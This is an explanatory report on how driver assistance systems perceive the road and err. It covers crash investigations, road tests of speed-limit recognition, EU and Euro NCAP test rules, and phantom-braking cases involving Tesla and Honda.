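# Perception errors of driver assistance systems on public roads: the field evidence

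## What does a driver assistance system perceive, and what counts as a perception error?

A driver assistance system warns, brakes, steers or controls speed while the human driver stays responsible for driving. Almost every new car has some form of it. In *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, announced that 20 manufacturers had kept a pledge to put automatic emergency braking on nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. The pledge's performance requirement was low, and a system could meet it by taking 10 mph off the car's speed in one test at 12 or 25 mph. Among 2023 models from nine makers that account for 80% of the US passenger fleet, 54% could centre themselves in a lane and 68% had adaptive cruise control.

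Those last figures come from *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. The report covers two nighttime crashes in early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E that was steering itself under its driver's supervision hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. The crashes killed three people. Investigators removed the cars' computers and had Ford decode the data, which makes the Mach-E a good example of how a car of this kind perceives the road.

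### The functions, and which of them run all the time

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the car without driver input when it predicts an imminent collision. In the Mach-E, the driver can turn AEB off, but it turns back on the next time the car starts. The accompanying forward collision warning, a chime and a display, cannot be turned off. The other functions operate only when the driver activates them.

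Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Traffic sign recognition uses a camera to find and read road signs. It feeds intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which shows the driver the current speed limit, based on the camera, a map or both, and warns when the car exceeds it. Some versions also push back on the accelerator or cap the speed. Ford's version ties the cruise speed to the detected limit, and the driver can set a tolerance of up to 20 mph above or below it, so a wrong limit can change how fast the car goes.

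A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, under the driver's constant supervision. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. It can run with AEB or ISA switched off, so anyone investigating why a car failed to brake must first establish which functions were on.

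SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that US regulators have adopted, defines the levels by how the driver and the car divide the driving. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the car takes over either steering or speed for a sustained stretch, as adaptive cruise control does, and at Level 2 it takes over both. From Level 3 upwards the car does the whole driving task, and the system is called an automated driving system. A Level 3 system still needs a person who can take over on request. A Level 4 system does not, within its set limits, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. SAE excludes AEB and collision warnings from the levels because they act only for a moment and don't change the driver's role.

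At Levels 1 and 2, part of that job is to watch for objects and events and react to them, which SAE calls object and event detection and response (OEDR). SAE describes a Level 2 feature as "capable of only limited OEDR", meaning that there are events it cannot recognise or cannot respond to. The level does not indicate how limited the feature's OEDR is. The manufacturer assigns the level, and the blog post *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* points out that a system might drive much like a robotaxi and still be Level 2 because the manufacturer says that a human supervisor is responsible for safety.

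SAE's definition of "system failure" also matters for counting errors, because it excludes temporary lapses caused by the inherent design limits of a Level 1 or 2 feature. A car that drives toward a stopped truck without slowing may have no fault that a workshop could find. A useful definition of perception error therefore has to compare the system's output with the actual road, not with the system's specification.

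### What the sensors measure

The Mach-E has a forward camera at the top of the windscreen, five radar units and a detailed map. Some other cars add lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. Two reviews, *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) and *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025), give much the same account of what each sensor is good for:

| Sensor | Measures well | Measures badly |
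|---|---|---|
| Camera | Objects, signs and lane markings, in rich detail | Scenes at night or in direct sun glare |
| Radar | Distance and speed, in darkness, rain, fog and snow | Fine detail; stationary objects; pedestrians, whose echo is weak. Metal can cause false detections |
| Lidar | Exact distance and three-dimensional shape, by day or night | Scenes in heavy rain, fog or snow |

Of the three, only the camera reads signs. Radar has limitations that matter for braking. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, explains that automotive radar measures range, horizontal angle and, from the Doppler shift of the echo, speed. Only the newer "4D" units also measure height. Without height, a bridge over the road is hard to tell from a truck stopped on the road, and the NTSB cites overpasses and bridge abutments as examples of objects that cause false radar detections. *AD²* (2026)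 notes that metal returns a strong echo while wood is virtually transparent to radar. A steel plate may therefore stand out where a wooden pallet hardly registers.

Lidar fills some of these gaps at extra cost, but it does not fill the gap in bad weather. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates both camera and lidar "poor" in heavy rain, fog, snow or dust, and radar "very good".

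### From one camera frame to the brakes

In detection, software searches a single frame from the forward camera for regions that probably contain something of interest, such as a vehicle, a person, a lane line or a sign. Classification gives each region a label, such as car, motorcycle, no-entry sign or speed limit sign. For a speed limit sign, the label includes the number on it. One neural network commonly does both jobs in a single pass.

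A single frame cannot show motion, so the system tracks each object across frames to estimate its direction and speed. An object's history can also affect how the system classifies it. Ford's cruise control counts a vehicle as "stationary" only if the sensors have never interpreted it as moving, so a car that brakes to a halt in full view is classified differently from one that was already stopped.

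The next step is fusion, which combines the objects detected by the camera with data from other sources. With radar, the system must decide which echo belongs to which object and how much weight to give each echo. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined five fusion algorithms and found that they rely heavily on the camera, whose data are dense. They filter and match the sparse radar points and weight them by confidence before using them. For speed limits, the second source is the map. When the map and camera disagree, Ford's software uses the camera's reading.

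Finally, the system decides whether to act, and each function has its own criteria. Ford's fusion software assigns the vehicle ahead a confidence score from 0 to 5, and AEB requires a 5. The collision warning has no such threshold, and a radar detection alone can trigger it for moving objects. The criteria differ because a needless warning annoys people, while needless emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision.

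The Mach-E that crashed in Philadelphia recorded this process five times a second for the last two seconds before impact. At two seconds, the log shows a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and nearly 5 metres to the right. It shows no vehicle from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, then a stationary vehicle 15 metres away at 0.4 seconds. Confidence was 0 throughout. The software never requested braking, and it requested a warning only in the final fifth of a second.

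The NTSB concluded that the first vehicle was probably a car that had just swerved around the obstruction. The second was the obstruction itself, a stopped Hyundai Elantra, which most likely entered the log through radar alone, since the camera system registered no threat. Yet a still picture taken by the same camera one second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 feet ahead, recognisable even at the saved resolution of 120 by 160 pixels. The software either never detected the Elantra in the camera images or lost it before adding it to the list of objects, and the stored data do not show at which step it failed.

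### Four kinds of error

A misreading happens when the system detects a real sign but gets its content wrong, for example by showing 80 on the dashboard for a dirty 30 sign.

A false detection occurs when the system reports an obstacle or sign that is absent or irrelevant. For example, a car brakes on an empty motorway because its system mistakes a steel overpass for a stopped vehicle. A missed detection is a failure to report something present and relevant, such as a broken-down car without lights in the lane ahead. Lowering the threshold for braking reduces missed detections but increases false ones.

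In a context error, the system recognises the object correctly but misjudges whether or how it applies to the car. For example, the camera correctly reads a 40 sign beside an exit ramp, but the dashboard shows 40 as the limit to a driver who is staying on the motorway.

The line between these types of error is not always clear. Suppose a car brakes on a bend because of a van on the hard shoulder. The software has detected and labelled the van correctly but wrongly placed it in the car's path, which is a context error. If the software had mistaken a guardrail for a van, that would be a false detection. The driver would feel the same jolt in both cases. "Phantom braking" is the usual name for sudden braking when no obstacle requires it, whatever the cause.

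A wrong speed limit on the dashboard can come from the map rather than the camera. The Philadelphia crash happened in a work zone with a posted limit of 45 mph, but the Mach-E's map, the most recent that Ford had, gave 55. If the dashboard had displayed that number, the map error would have looked to the driver like a misread sign.

### Perception error, planning error or driver error

A system can perceive a hazard correctly and still respond wrongly. To the driver, this is a planning error, though the engineers may have intended the response. For example, above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles even when it has detected them. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this rule because signs, overpasses and bridge abutments can be mistaken for stopped cars at long range, and braking for them would endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not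 mention the rule.

A Mach-E on cruise control at 70 mph might close on a stopped car without slowing down for several reasons. The sensors may have missed the car or detected it with too little confidence. The cruise control may also have disregarded it by design, leaving AEB as the only function that could brake, and the driver may have switched AEB off. The driver and a roadside witness would see the same thing in each case.

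Drivers also make errors in these situations, mainly by failing to supervise the system. In the other crash, in San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for about one second of the last five and at the navigation screen for the rest. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and the system's inability "to detect and respond to" the stationary car as a contributing factor. That phrase covers both perception and planning, and the evidence hardly allowed the NTSB to separate them. Data from other modules showed that AEB was on and had not requested braking, but the module that should have stored the detections had recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a loss of power; the car's hazard lights were flashing when the police arrived. Even with the hardware and the manufacturer's help, federal investigators could not determine whether the camera or radar ever registered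 the Honda in the lane.

### Why most errors leave no trace

Far more often, the driver steps in and no crash follows. SAE International illustrates supervision with a driver who notices that adaptive cruise control is not keeping its distance in a curve, and brakes. The system has erred, and the driver has done the job that Level 2 assigns to drivers.

The car is unlikely to have kept any record of the error. According to the NTSB, the Mach-E's main BlueCruise module saves data when particular events trigger it, such as activation of the airbag module or of AEB. The driver-monitoring module also responds to hard braking by the driver, but it mostly stores where the driver was looking and how the pedals and steering wheel moved. A misread sign, a slight unnecessary slowdown, or a missed car for which the driver brakes in good time triggers neither module. A false AEB activation should leave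 a record in the BlueCruise module, but reading it requires someone to remove the module and Ford to decrypt the data.

Telematics, the data a car sends to its maker over a mobile connection, might fill the gap. One of Ford's programmes logs speed, position, lane markings and BlueCruise status once a second on highways where hands-free driving is possible, unless the owner opts out. It recorded neither crash, because logging stopped five and a half minutes before one and never started on the other trip.

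By design, the Mach-E records neither the speed limit its system detects nor whether ISA is on. Before the Philadelphia crash, the car passed 45 mph signs at four places, and no one can tell whether the camera read any of them. US law does not require manufacturers to record how driver assistance functions behave, so each manufacturer decides what to keep. The federal reporting order for Level 2 systems covers only crashes.

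The US road safety agency, NHTSA, also needs more data on false-positive braking. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release from November 2026, it proposed moving the deadline for its AEB standard from 2029 to 2031 and asked the public to submit such data.

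## How often do cars misread speed limits and other signs?

In June 2026 Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles and rates them for insurers, published results from a road test of intelligent speed assistance (ISA). Over more than three weeks, its engineers drove an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 a little over 4,500 miles on many kinds of road. They measured the share of the distance each car covered with the correct limit on its display (distance-based accuracy) and the share of limit changes it got right (event-based accuracy).

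| Car | Right by distance | Right by event | Limit changes wrong, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | 1 in 4 |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% | 1 in 6 |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% | 1 in 10 |

The figures for all three cars come from Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, whose reporter watched some of the Tesla's testing. Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. The failures are therefore wrong limits, changes the car missed altogether, and updates that came more than two seconds late. At 70 mph, a car covers about 63 metres in two seconds.

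Neither score measures how far a wrong limit was from the real one. The BMW was wrong least often, but Yousif Al-Ani, the engineer who leads this work at Thatcham, told Auto Express that its errors were much larger than the Tesla's, which were usually 10 mph too high or too low. All three cars also displayed limits that do not exist in UK law. Awan (2026) reported in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that the testers saw 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph several times.

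Three cars are too few to represent the whole market. Thatcham says 10% of new cars have comparable systems. The press accounts don't give the number of limit changes behind the percentages, so it is hard to know how much luck affected each score. As a rough range, these cars got between one in ten and one in four changes of limit wrong on British roads.

### Why the two scores differ so much

Suppose a car drives 100 km and the speed limit changes 20 times. The car gets five of those changes wrong and displays the wrong limit for 1.6 km each time, or 8 km in total. Its distance-based accuracy is 92%, but its event-based accuracy is 75%, because it handled 15 of the 20 changes correctly.

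The MG's results look much like this. The size of the gap depends on how long each error lasts, and the published scores allow a rough estimate. If every error starts at a limit change, dividing the share of distance that was wrong by the share of events that were wrong gives the length of a typical error as a fraction of the average stretch between changes. That fraction is about a third for the MG, a sixth for the BMW and an eighth for the Tesla. The Tesla made more errors than the BMW but seems to have corrected them sooner.

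Motorway driving widens the gap between distance-based and event-based accuracy. If the example included another 100 km of motorway with one constant limit that the car displayed correctly, distance-based accuracy would rise from 92% to 96% and event-based accuracy would stay at 75%, even though the car would be no better at reading signs.

Thatcham prefers the event score because it tests the car when the driver most needs the information. A driver who has been in a 30 mph zone for ten minutes hardly needs a display to show the limit. But the event score treats an error that lasts three seconds the same as one that lasts ten miles. A fair test would use both scores and also record the size of the errors.

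### The EU approval test

The European Union has required ISA on all new cars since July 2024. The test that a system must pass is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), and it uses distance. The car drives 400 km on public roads, with at least a quarter of the route on urban roads, a quarter on other non-motorway roads and a quarter on motorways and similar roads. At least 15% of the distance must be in darkness. The testers then calculate

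TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%

where d_correct is the distance with the right limit and d_total the whole distance on which a sign, a signal or a national default set the limit. The result must reach 90% overall and 80% on each type of road. The car in the example above would pass, provided that its errors did not cluster on one type.

The formula does not count limit changes. The testers need only check that the car adopts each new limit "at a reasonable distance" from the point where it applies. Press reports of the Thatcham study mention a stricter rule, that the display must change within two seconds of passing the sign, but this rule belongs to a separate test. In that test, the testers place at least three different speed limit signs, including an electronic one, where the car's map has no record of them, and the car must get all of them right within two seconds. The test is event-based,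 but it covers only a handful of signs, which the car meets one at a time and in plain view.

The test conditions all favor the car. The requirement covers signs that meet the national standard, show no significant damage and have no leaves, snow or dirt over them. The camera must have a clear view for at least a second, without blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. The manufacturer agrees the route with the testers and the approval authority, who may accept the manufacturer's own data for parts of it.

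The regulation also excuses cars from working out limits that depend on the time of day, the weather or a trailer. A system that cannot take such a condition into account may assume the most common case. Drivers on ordinary roads must still observe these limits. The University of Queensland (2026) published an account of 100 days with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system. The problems it describes include limits that apply only at certain times, such as those in school zones.

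Some of this is understandable, since an approval test has to give similar results when repeated, and a manufacturer could reasonably object to failing because of a muddy sign. Still, a car can pass even if it shows the wrong limit for 40 km out of 400 in good conditions. The MG's 91.3% in Britain is just above that 90% pass mark, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because Thatcham's drive was not the approval test.

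### New road checks in 2026

Euro NCAP, the independent body that gives new cars their star ratings, used to check speed limit displays on a 100 km route. Its *On-road driving* says the route often covered only one set of road markings per country. Under the old procedure, the MG's speed assistance was rated "adequate". Autocar points out that the BMW 5 Series, whose rating also covers the i5, received the same rating. The ratings therefore did not distinguish between the best and worst cars in Thatcham's test.

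The replacement is much longer. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) requires at least 2,000 km in three to five countries, on a route that Euro NCAP chooses. It scores both distance and events, with a threshold of 80% for each and a 10% tolerance for events. An event is any change in the real limit or the displayed one, so a car that briefly shows 100 mph in the middle of a 60 mph road loses marks even though it has passed no new sign. To count as correct, the display must change within two seconds before or after the real limit does.

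Two features of the protocol favour the manufacturers. At least 60% of the distance driven in each country is on highways, which raises the distance score for the reason given above. The event score includes only the kinds of speed limit that the manufacturer claims its system can handle.

In an early result, published on 2 September 2026, Euro NCAP (2026) reported that the speed limit recognition of the AION UT, a Chinese electric hatchback, had been 68% accurate on the road. The car still received five stars, which contradicts the statement in What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* that only cars with 80% or more could get the top rating. This was possible because accuracy is worth 4 of the 40 points for vehicle assistance, which is itself only part of the rating.

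What Car? also rode along on a 35-mile demonstration of the new method with five cars. A Volvo EX90 caught 76% of limit changes and showed the correct limit for 80% of the distance, for an overall score of 78%. A Kia EV3 caught 87% of changes and scored 92% overall. The Mazda CX-80 showed the correct limit for 98% of the distance but scored only 87% overall. If Euro NCAP averages the two measures, as it appears to have done for the Volvo, the Mazda caught only about 76% of changes. That would be the same gap between the two measures that Thatcham found, in a car that Thatcham did not test. Euro NCAP warned that data from such a short route do not represent the cars' real performance, and 35 miles cannot contain many limit changes.

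### How the camera fails, how the map fails, and who wins when they disagree

ISA gets speed limits from a camera and a map. The camera can detect only the signs that the car passes. The map stores a limit for each stretch of road, and ISA relies on satellite positioning to tell which stretch the car is on.

A 2021 test in Croatia examined the camera almost in isolation. The researchers borrowed 17 cars from 14 brands, most of them built in 2020, and set up new signs along a 1.2 km road on a university campus in Zagreb. The results cover seven of the signs, four speed limits and three bans on overtaking. Each car passed them once in each of nine conditions, in dry daylight, at 40 to 60 km/h.

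When the signs were unaltered, the cars displayed 73% of them correctly and 5% wrongly. One car displayed a 90 as a 30. They displayed nothing for the rest, mainly because some brands' systems do not handle overtaking bans. The researchers then used pieces of paper to alter the symbols slightly, for example to make a 60 look more like an 80. Correct readings fell to 20% with one type of alteration and 4% with another. Even replacing the red border with a black one raised the share of signs for which the cars displayed nothing from about 22% to 36%.

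These rates are now dated. The older cars in Zagreb displayed a wrong sign in 5% of cases (six of 119 readings), while newer cars in Britain got at least 10% of speed limit changes wrong. The measures differ, because Thatcham counts a missed speed limit as an error, while the Croatian test puts it in a separate category. But the comparison suggests that reading the number on a clean sign is the easier part of the task.

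Some signs on real roads are harder to read or interpret. The Tesla in Thatcham's test had trouble reading LED signs, possibly because they can flicker too fast for the eye to notice and a short camera exposure can catch them partly dark. Other signs set a limit without showing a number, such as the sign at the entrance to a town, and the system needs country-specific rules to interpret them. Still others are legible but apply to a different lane or road.

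The map has different weaknesses. Al-Ani said that the Tesla struggled in the countryside because its map data were worse there. A map also lacks a temporary limit put up last week unless someone has sent the car an update. Even the newest map can be wrong, as the Ford's was in the Philadelphia work zone. The European Commission requires manufacturers to offer free map updates at least once a year for seven years, but it requires the system to stay reliable for 14. After the seventh year, manufacturers may charge for updates, and owners who don't pay will drive with ageing maps.

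When the camera and the map disagree, Ford's software gives priority to the camera. A draft of the EU regulation, marked up with changes by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), also said that real signs should always take precedence over other inputs. The two-second test in the final version encourages manufacturers to do the same, because a car that used its map instead of a newly placed sign would fail. But one bad camera reading can then replace a correct map entry. This is the most likely cause of the 100 mph limits shown in Britain, since no correct map of the country contains one. Al-Ani proposes discarding any reading that is not a recognised limit in the country concerned. That would be easy to do and would remove the most absurd errors, but not errors such as showing 40 in a 30 zone.

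A system can also read a sign correctly and still show the driver a different limit. In July 2026 Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Tesla with FSD for about 400 km over three days. According to *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, the screen often gave the speed limit as 50 in 30 km/h zones around Brussels, even though it also showed that the system had recognised the 30 signs. The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches, where it averaged 44 km/h.

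An outdated map entry or a default urban limit of 50 km/h would both produce this pattern, and the test cannot distinguish between them. Johanna.be advocates for a cause and looked for problems specifically in the streets it cares about. Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions, but in September 2026 it published a study reporting that cars using FSD do not speed excessively and keep pace with the traffic around them. That may well be true and would explain some of the 44 km/h, but not why the display showed 50 next to a 30 km/h sign.

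There is much less evidence about other signs than about speed limits. Besides the findings on overtaking bans in Zagreb, there is little more than a report that the same Tesla tried to overtake cyclists on Belgian streets where the law forbids it. Nobody outside Tesla can say whether its cameras missed the signs or its software did not apply the rule.

### When the reading sets the cruise speed

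A misread limit causes a needless or missing chime if ISA only warns, but it is more serious if the system controls the car's speed. Under the EU rules, an ISA system that is on during cruise control must either try to reduce the speed to the limit it perceives or warn the driver by sight and sound. If it reduces the speed, it may slow a passenger car by up to 3 metres per second every second. At that rate, a car on a 70 mph road that misreads a sign as 30 would slow to 30 mph in about six seconds. The driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator, but someone using cruise control usually has a foot off the pedal.

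Errors in the other direction make the car speed up. Euro NCAP gives up to eight points to cruise control that takes its set speed from the limit reading, compared with five for a limiter that only caps the speed. To earn them, the car must adopt the new speed, or offer it to the driver, within five seconds of a change in the limit. If the new speed is higher, the car must start to accelerate when traffic allows. The manufacturer decides whether the driver has to confirm first.

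That choice matters a good deal given the error rates in Thatcham's test. A driver who is asked to confirm a false 100 mph limit can ignore it, but without confirmation the car begins to accelerate and the driver has to notice why. Thatcham warned that implausible limits could cause harsh braking or acceleration in cars that link the two functions, but it didn't count such events. People in the car would probably call the braking phantom braking, even though the cause was a wrong speed limit rather than an imaginary obstacle.

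In a separate assessment of highway assistance, Euro NCAP graded the BYD Atto 3 "Not Recommended", partly because its speed assistance did not interpret road signs correctly. The car's performance when the driver fails to respond was the more serious weakness.

### Do drivers switch it off because it is wrong?

"This is exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off," Al-Ani told Auto Express about the MG's score. But Thatcham tested cars and did not study drivers' behaviour, and the surveys of drivers only partly support his claim.

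The British consumer organisation Which? found that 46% of people with speed assistance switched it off some of the time, and most of them said they felt they did not need it. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) summarises a German survey of more than 500 truck drivers, in which only 16% turned ISA off, against 56% for lane keeping. Truck drivers are not typical of all drivers, and neither survey measured how much of their driving people do without the system. Switching off speed assistance is common, but how common is uncertain, and nobody has shown that wrong limits are the main reason.

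Correct warnings can be just as irritating. If a system uses sound, EU rules require the warning to start after six seconds at any speed over the perceived limit, and after three seconds at 30% over. Adriano Palao, who runs the new road test at Euro NCAP, told What Car? that he saw no benefit in the audible warnings and that Euro NCAP had no power over them. Even a perfectly accurate ISA system would chime at every driver who drifts a little over the limit, and some of them would turn it off.

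Better data ought to exist, because the EU regulation obliges manufacturers to tell the approval authorities what share of time or distance their cars travel with ISA on, and how often drivers override the limit that the car perceives. The authorities had to pass this on to the European Commission from July 2024 and at least every six months for two years after that. Comparing these figures with accuracy scores for each model would show whether drivers of less accurate cars switch ISA off more. But the authorities aggregate the figures before passing them on, which may hide the differences between models, and nobody has to report whether the displayed limits were right.

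The European Commission makes the safety case for ISA, arguing that even a slight reduction in speed does a lot to prevent accidents or make them less severe. Brake, a British road safety charity that What Car? cites, counts speed as a factor in 59% of road deaths in 2024. ETSC also supports ISA, but says in *Euro NCAP* (2026) that the system's effectiveness "depends entirely" on its reliability, and welcomes the new road tests for that reason.

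"Entirely" seems too strong for a system that only warns. Even the MG showed the right limit for more than 90% of the distance, and a false chime does little harm to a driver who can see the sign. A driver who switches the system off loses the correct warnings as well as the false ones until the next start, when EU rules require it to come back on. Errors like the 50 shown in Belgian 30 zones most weaken the case for leaving it on, because the car then gives no warning at a speed that is dangerous for pedestrians.

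Automatic speed control needs a higher standard, and drivers seem warier of it. IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (draft, June 2026) reports that about half of US drivers would accept a system that actively slowed the car. Al-Ani suggests at least 90% accuracy by event for ISA in general. Of the three cars Thatcham drove, only the BMW would pass, by 0.3 percentage points, and the limits it got wrong were off by much more than the Tesla's.

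## Why do cars brake when nothing is in the way?

A car travelling at 70 mph needs about 61 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 8 m/s². An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system that detects a stopped truck at that distance can prevent the crash only by braking at once. Waiting would improve the evidence, because a closer truck fills more of the camera image and returns a stronger radar echo, but with a delay of half a second the car would cover another 16 metres before braking and hit the truck at about 35 mph.

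The system therefore has to act on incomplete evidence, and its designers must decide how much is enough. Ford's software, for example, requires the highest of its six confidence scores before AEB brakes. With a lower threshold, a car brakes earlier and responds to more real hazards, but it also brakes more often for harmless things.

Engineers plot this choice as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of real emergencies caught against the rate of false activations at each threshold. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve. Catching more emergencies without adding false activations requires better sensors or software.

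Manufacturers have cited the trade-off in objecting to the standard in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which requires AEB on new light vehicles. They are right if they keep the same sensors and software and only lower the threshold. Greg Brannon, who directs automotive engineering at the US motoring organisation AAA, disagreed in Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say* (2024), saying that consumers would have to accept an imperfect technology and that "automakers are going to have to get comfortable with pushing that envelope". The article also mentions better sensors, which are expensive and will get cheaper only when companies make them at scale.

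### How many false alarms for each real emergency?

Suppose that a driver meets one real emergency every 100,000 miles and AEB catches 95% of them. Suppose also that the system brakes falsely once every 50,000 miles. These numbers are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy. Over a million miles there are 10 real emergencies, of which AEB catches 9.5 on average, and 20 false activations:

share of activations that are false = 20 / (20 + 9.5) ≈ 68%

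About two thirds of the activations are false because real emergencies are so rare. The system misses only one emergency in 20, and it seldom brakes by mistake. At an average of 50 mph, driving a million miles takes 20,000 hours. If the system checks ten times a second whether to brake, it makes 720 million decisions over that distance and brakes wrongly in one of every 36 million.

Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have a false activation about every four years and a real emergency about every eight. An owner could easily keep the car for five years and have the AEB activate only when there was no emergency.

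Now suppose the manufacturer raises the threshold. False activations fall by half, to 10 per million miles, and the share of emergencies caught drops from 95% to 85%. False activations still make up 54% of all activations. Per million miles, the change prevents ten false activations, but the system misses one more emergency. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a false activation does. If nearly all of them end with a startled driver and no collision, the lower threshold is better. If one in ten causes a crash as bad as the one that AEB would have prevented, the two settings do equal harm.

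### Tesla's slowdowns on the highway

In the nine months to February 2022, NHTSA received 354 complaints about Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars braking on highways for no visible reason. Owners said the braking happened at random and often several times in one drive, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). The agency opened a preliminary evaluation (PE22002), the first stage of a US defect investigation. The evaluation eventually covered 695,000 cars from model years 2021 and 2022 and ended on 29 June 2026 without a recall. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the two-page closing document, contains the findings.

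The braking came from adaptive cruise control, used alone or as part of Tesla's Level 2 systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), and did not happen when these were off. NHTSA treats this braking as separate from automatic emergency braking (AEB), which is always on in these cars and sounds an alarm when it intervenes. Cruise control can probably use a lower threshold for braking than AEB, because slowing a little for an uncertain detection usually does less harm than an emergency stop.

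Owners typically reported that their cars slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lane. NHTSA identified no collisions.

Taking the middle of both ranges, a typical event is a loss of 15 mph, or 6.7 metres per second, in two seconds:

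6.7 / 2 ≈ 3.35 m/s², and 3.35 / 9.81 ≈ 0.34 g

This is slightly more than the 3 m/s² at which EU rules let intelligent speed assistance slow a car. The full range is much wider. At the low end, losing 10 mph in three seconds is 0.15 g, which a passenger might take for a driver easing off. At the high end, losing 20 mph in one second is 0.91 g, close to the hardest braking a car can manage on a dry road. The closing document does not indicate how common the hard events were.

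Measurements exist that could settle this. In July 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for the peak and average deceleration in 148 clips already classified as false positive slowdowns, and for data on 2023 and 2024 cars for comparison (*Information Request ID PE22-002-02*, 2024). The closing document contains neither, so the 0.34 g figure is based on what startled drivers remembered.

NHTSA closed the case mainly because it judged that the slowdowns posed a "low demonstrated hazard". The cars stayed in their lanes, and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. That is plausible for a typical event, though much of the safety came from the drivers behind. A driver following two seconds behind at 70 mph has a gap of about 63 metres. If the Tesla ahead loses 15 mph over two seconds and the driver behind does not react in that time, the gap shrinks by about 7 metres. A tailgater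 half a second behind starts with only 16 metres, and after the same two seconds has 9 metres left and is closing at 15 mph.

### The missing radar and the falling number of complaints

In mid-2021 Tesla switched from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. NHTSA found that Tesla's complaint and field data showed "some behavior that aligned with" this change. The timing fits the idea that removing radar made phantom braking worse but does not prove it, because the rise in complaints that prompted the investigation began in November 2021, several months after the switch, and Tesla was also changing its software during that period.

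Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the unexpected slowdowns. NHTSA counted 45 reported incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. It had received 1,182 owner complaints by the end of its investigation. If the yearly counts refer to the same complaints, about 760 of them arrived between the opening of the investigation and the end of 2023, mostly after the updates were available, which makes it less clear that the updates fixed the problem.

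Publicity accounts for some of these complaints. NHTSA noted that complaints rose around the time of a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. People who read the news may have reported slowdowns from months before. Complaints later fell so far that the software probably did improve, although some owners may have got used to the braking, stopped using cruise control or decided that another complaint was pointless.

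NHTSA also wrote that closing the case "does not constitute a finding" that no safety defect exists, and it can reopen the matter.

### What can zero crashes prove?

After removing duplicates, NHTSA had about 25,900 reports from owners and Tesla together, and no crash among them. The true risk of a crash per slowdown could still be above zero, since a rare event can fail to turn up even in a large sample. Statistics can put an upper limit on it. Call the risk p. If the reports are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no crash in all of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 25,900 times. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

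(1 − p)^25,900 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / 25,900 ≈ 1 / 8,600

If the risk were higher than about 1 in 8,600, a result of zero crashes would have been very unlikely.

The independence assumption is doubtful. The closing document also gives a count of 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers. If all the reports came from those cars, each car produced about seven on average, and seven reports from one careful driver on one quiet commute are not seven independent tests. Counting each car once raises the limit to about 1 in 1,200. The right limit is probably between the two figures.

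The calculation also assumes that someone would have reported a crash to NHTSA or Tesla as phantom braking. But a driver whose car is hit from behind may deal only with an insurer, and the driver who hit it may never learn why it slowed down. Finally, the calculation assumes that reported slowdowns resemble unreported ones. People are more likely to report a frightening event than a mild one, so the average slowdown may be less risky than a reported one.

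Even if at most 1 in 8,600 slowdowns led to a crash, there could still have been crashes if slowdowns were common enough. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many slowdowns there were. If a million went unreported, up to about 116 of them could have led to crashes.

### Honda's emergency braking

Honda's cases concern AEB, which the company calls the Collision Mitigation Braking System (CMBS). One owner's complaint to NHTSA describes a 2020 CR-V that the family had bought ten days earlier. According to the complaint, the owner's husband was driving through a green light in San Francisco, with nothing ahead and his foot on the accelerator, when the car braked abruptly and the accelerator stopped responding. Nobody has verified the account. It differs from the typical Tesla complaint because Tesla drivers could usually end the slowdown by pressing the accelerator.

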